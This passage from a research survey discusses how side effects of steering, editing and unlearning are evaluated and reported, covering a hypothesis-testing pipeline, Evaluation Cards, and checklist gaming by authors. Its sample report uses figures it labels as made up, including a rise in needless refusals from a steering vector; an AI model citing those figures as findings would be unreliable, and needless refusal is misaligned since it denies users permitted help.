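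The unlearned model more often left blanks or gave vague and incorrect answers when completing sentences about people and other subjects. The effect was mild. The best hypothesis had an area under the ROC curve of 0.644, where 0.5 is chance.

Writing and testing 200 hypotheses about the edited model cost about $20 in fees for the outside models, not counting answer generation. The results depend heavily on the prompts. With the personality statements alone, unlearning would have appeared to have no side effects. The results also depend on the model that does the rating. Using a Gemini model as the rater reduced the average number of hypotheses that passed for the edited model from 29.3 to 14.0 per set of prompts.

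A hypothesis often combines several differences, so passing the test doesn't show that every part is true. The pipeline also samples typical answers, so it can miss rare failures and those that appear only under attack. Pope and colleagues did not try the pipeline on activation steering, but it should work there too because it needs only the outputs of the two models.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for AI evaluations in general that collects published results and shows readers what is missing. It indicates whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the result is comparable with others. The researchers note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms that they must fill in themselves, so their software gathers most of the information from existing sources.

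An analysis of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models found large gaps in reporting. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Among 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, about half contained scores that differed by more than the analysis's 5% threshold.

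The comparability signal could help with baselines. It would flag a discrepancy like the one between the original and later LoRA scores on AxBench.

The scheme suits interventions less well because it files each result under a model, a benchmark and a metric. A model steered at two strengths would presumably have to appear as two separate models. The scheme doesn't link them to the unsteered model, separate the target effect from side effects, or record which rival methods the researchers tried. An extension for interventions would need to do at least these three things and also record the method, layer and strength.

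### A sample report

The table applies several of these proposals to an imaginary paper about a steering vector that makes a chatbot correct users' factual errors. All the figures are made up. The last column shows whose proposal or evaluation each entry follows.

| Item | Entry | Follows |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Ordinary users of an online service; no tests with jailbreaks | Thaker and colleagues |
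| Test | 300 open-ended messages containing an error; success means at least 20 points more corrections | Pres and colleagues |
| Target effect | Errors corrected: 41% unsteered, 58% at strength 2, 69% at strength 4, 74% at strength 8 | Yang and colleagues |
| Likelihoods at strength 4 | Correcting replies more likely, agreeing replies less likely | Pres and colleagues |
| Another behaviour | A vector for admitting ignorance, under the same test: 9-point gain | Pres and colleagues |
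| Listed side effects at strength 4 | Knowledge quiz down 0.8 points, fluency down 1 point, needless refusals up 1 point | Yang and colleagues |
| Users who were right | Wrongly corrected: 4% unsteered, 19% at strength 4 | Yuan and Vlachos |
| Unexpected side effects | 23 of 200 hypotheses passed; main theme: a curt tone, even towards bereaved users | Pope and colleagues |
| Rival methods | One-sentence prompt: 71% of errors corrected, 6% of correct users wrongly corrected; no comparison with fine-tuning | Wu and colleagues |

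An abstract could truthfully say that steering increased corrections by 28 points and lowered quiz accuracy by less than one. Steering looks much worse in the full report, which shows that part of the vector's effect is to make the model disagree with everyone, and that a single sentence in the prompt corrects slightly more errors with far fewer false corrections. The report also shows that fine-tuning was not tried.

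### Cost, empty compliance and new targets

Most of this sample report would take little extra work, mainly writing messages from users who are right, trying a prompt, and running the search for side effects. Fine-tuning a rival model costs more, and small teams may be unable to afford it. Lan and colleagues would keep requirements to a minimum, while Reuel and colleagues make every field optional. Both approaches would reduce the burden, but authors could then leave out the results that make their method look worst.

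Authors can also complete a checklist without giving it much substance. They could list "the unmodified model" under baselines and still avoid the comparison that matters. Even a well-designed test can be misused. Thaker and colleagues found papers that claimed success on the same PKU-SafeRLHF questions they had used for training, although the benchmark supplied separate test questions.

Checking the experiment itself may help. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes AI agents that read a project's write-up and run its code. Across 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI systems, the agents found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. But code can run without errors and still compute the wrong score, as it did in teacher-forced evaluations of editing.

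Researchers who know which side effects a standard list includes can tune their methods to avoid those and neglect the rest. An open-ended search is harder to game, though developers who knew its prompts could still adjust a method until few hypotheses about side effects passed. Using a stable public set of questions and a smaller hidden set that changes might make such tuning harder.

### Signs of adoption

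Some recent papers already follow parts of these proposals. Heyman and Vandeputte compare steering with prompting, report the judge's three marks separately, and plot the strength of a trait against coherence. They may have done so for other reasons, since AxBench already included a score for prompting. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of activation steering, goes further by registering its plans in advance, fixing the pass marks, reporting failed tests, and releasing scripts that regenerate several of the main results in under a minute without a GPU. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, proposes judging methods on five complementary dimensions because no single one is enough.

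These are individual examples, and nobody seems to have counted how many papers on steering, editing or unlearning meet any of the proposed standards. Wider evidence suggests that practices like those in *SteerCheck* are rare. Reuel and colleagues' collection of 635 benchmarks included a field for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty for all of them.
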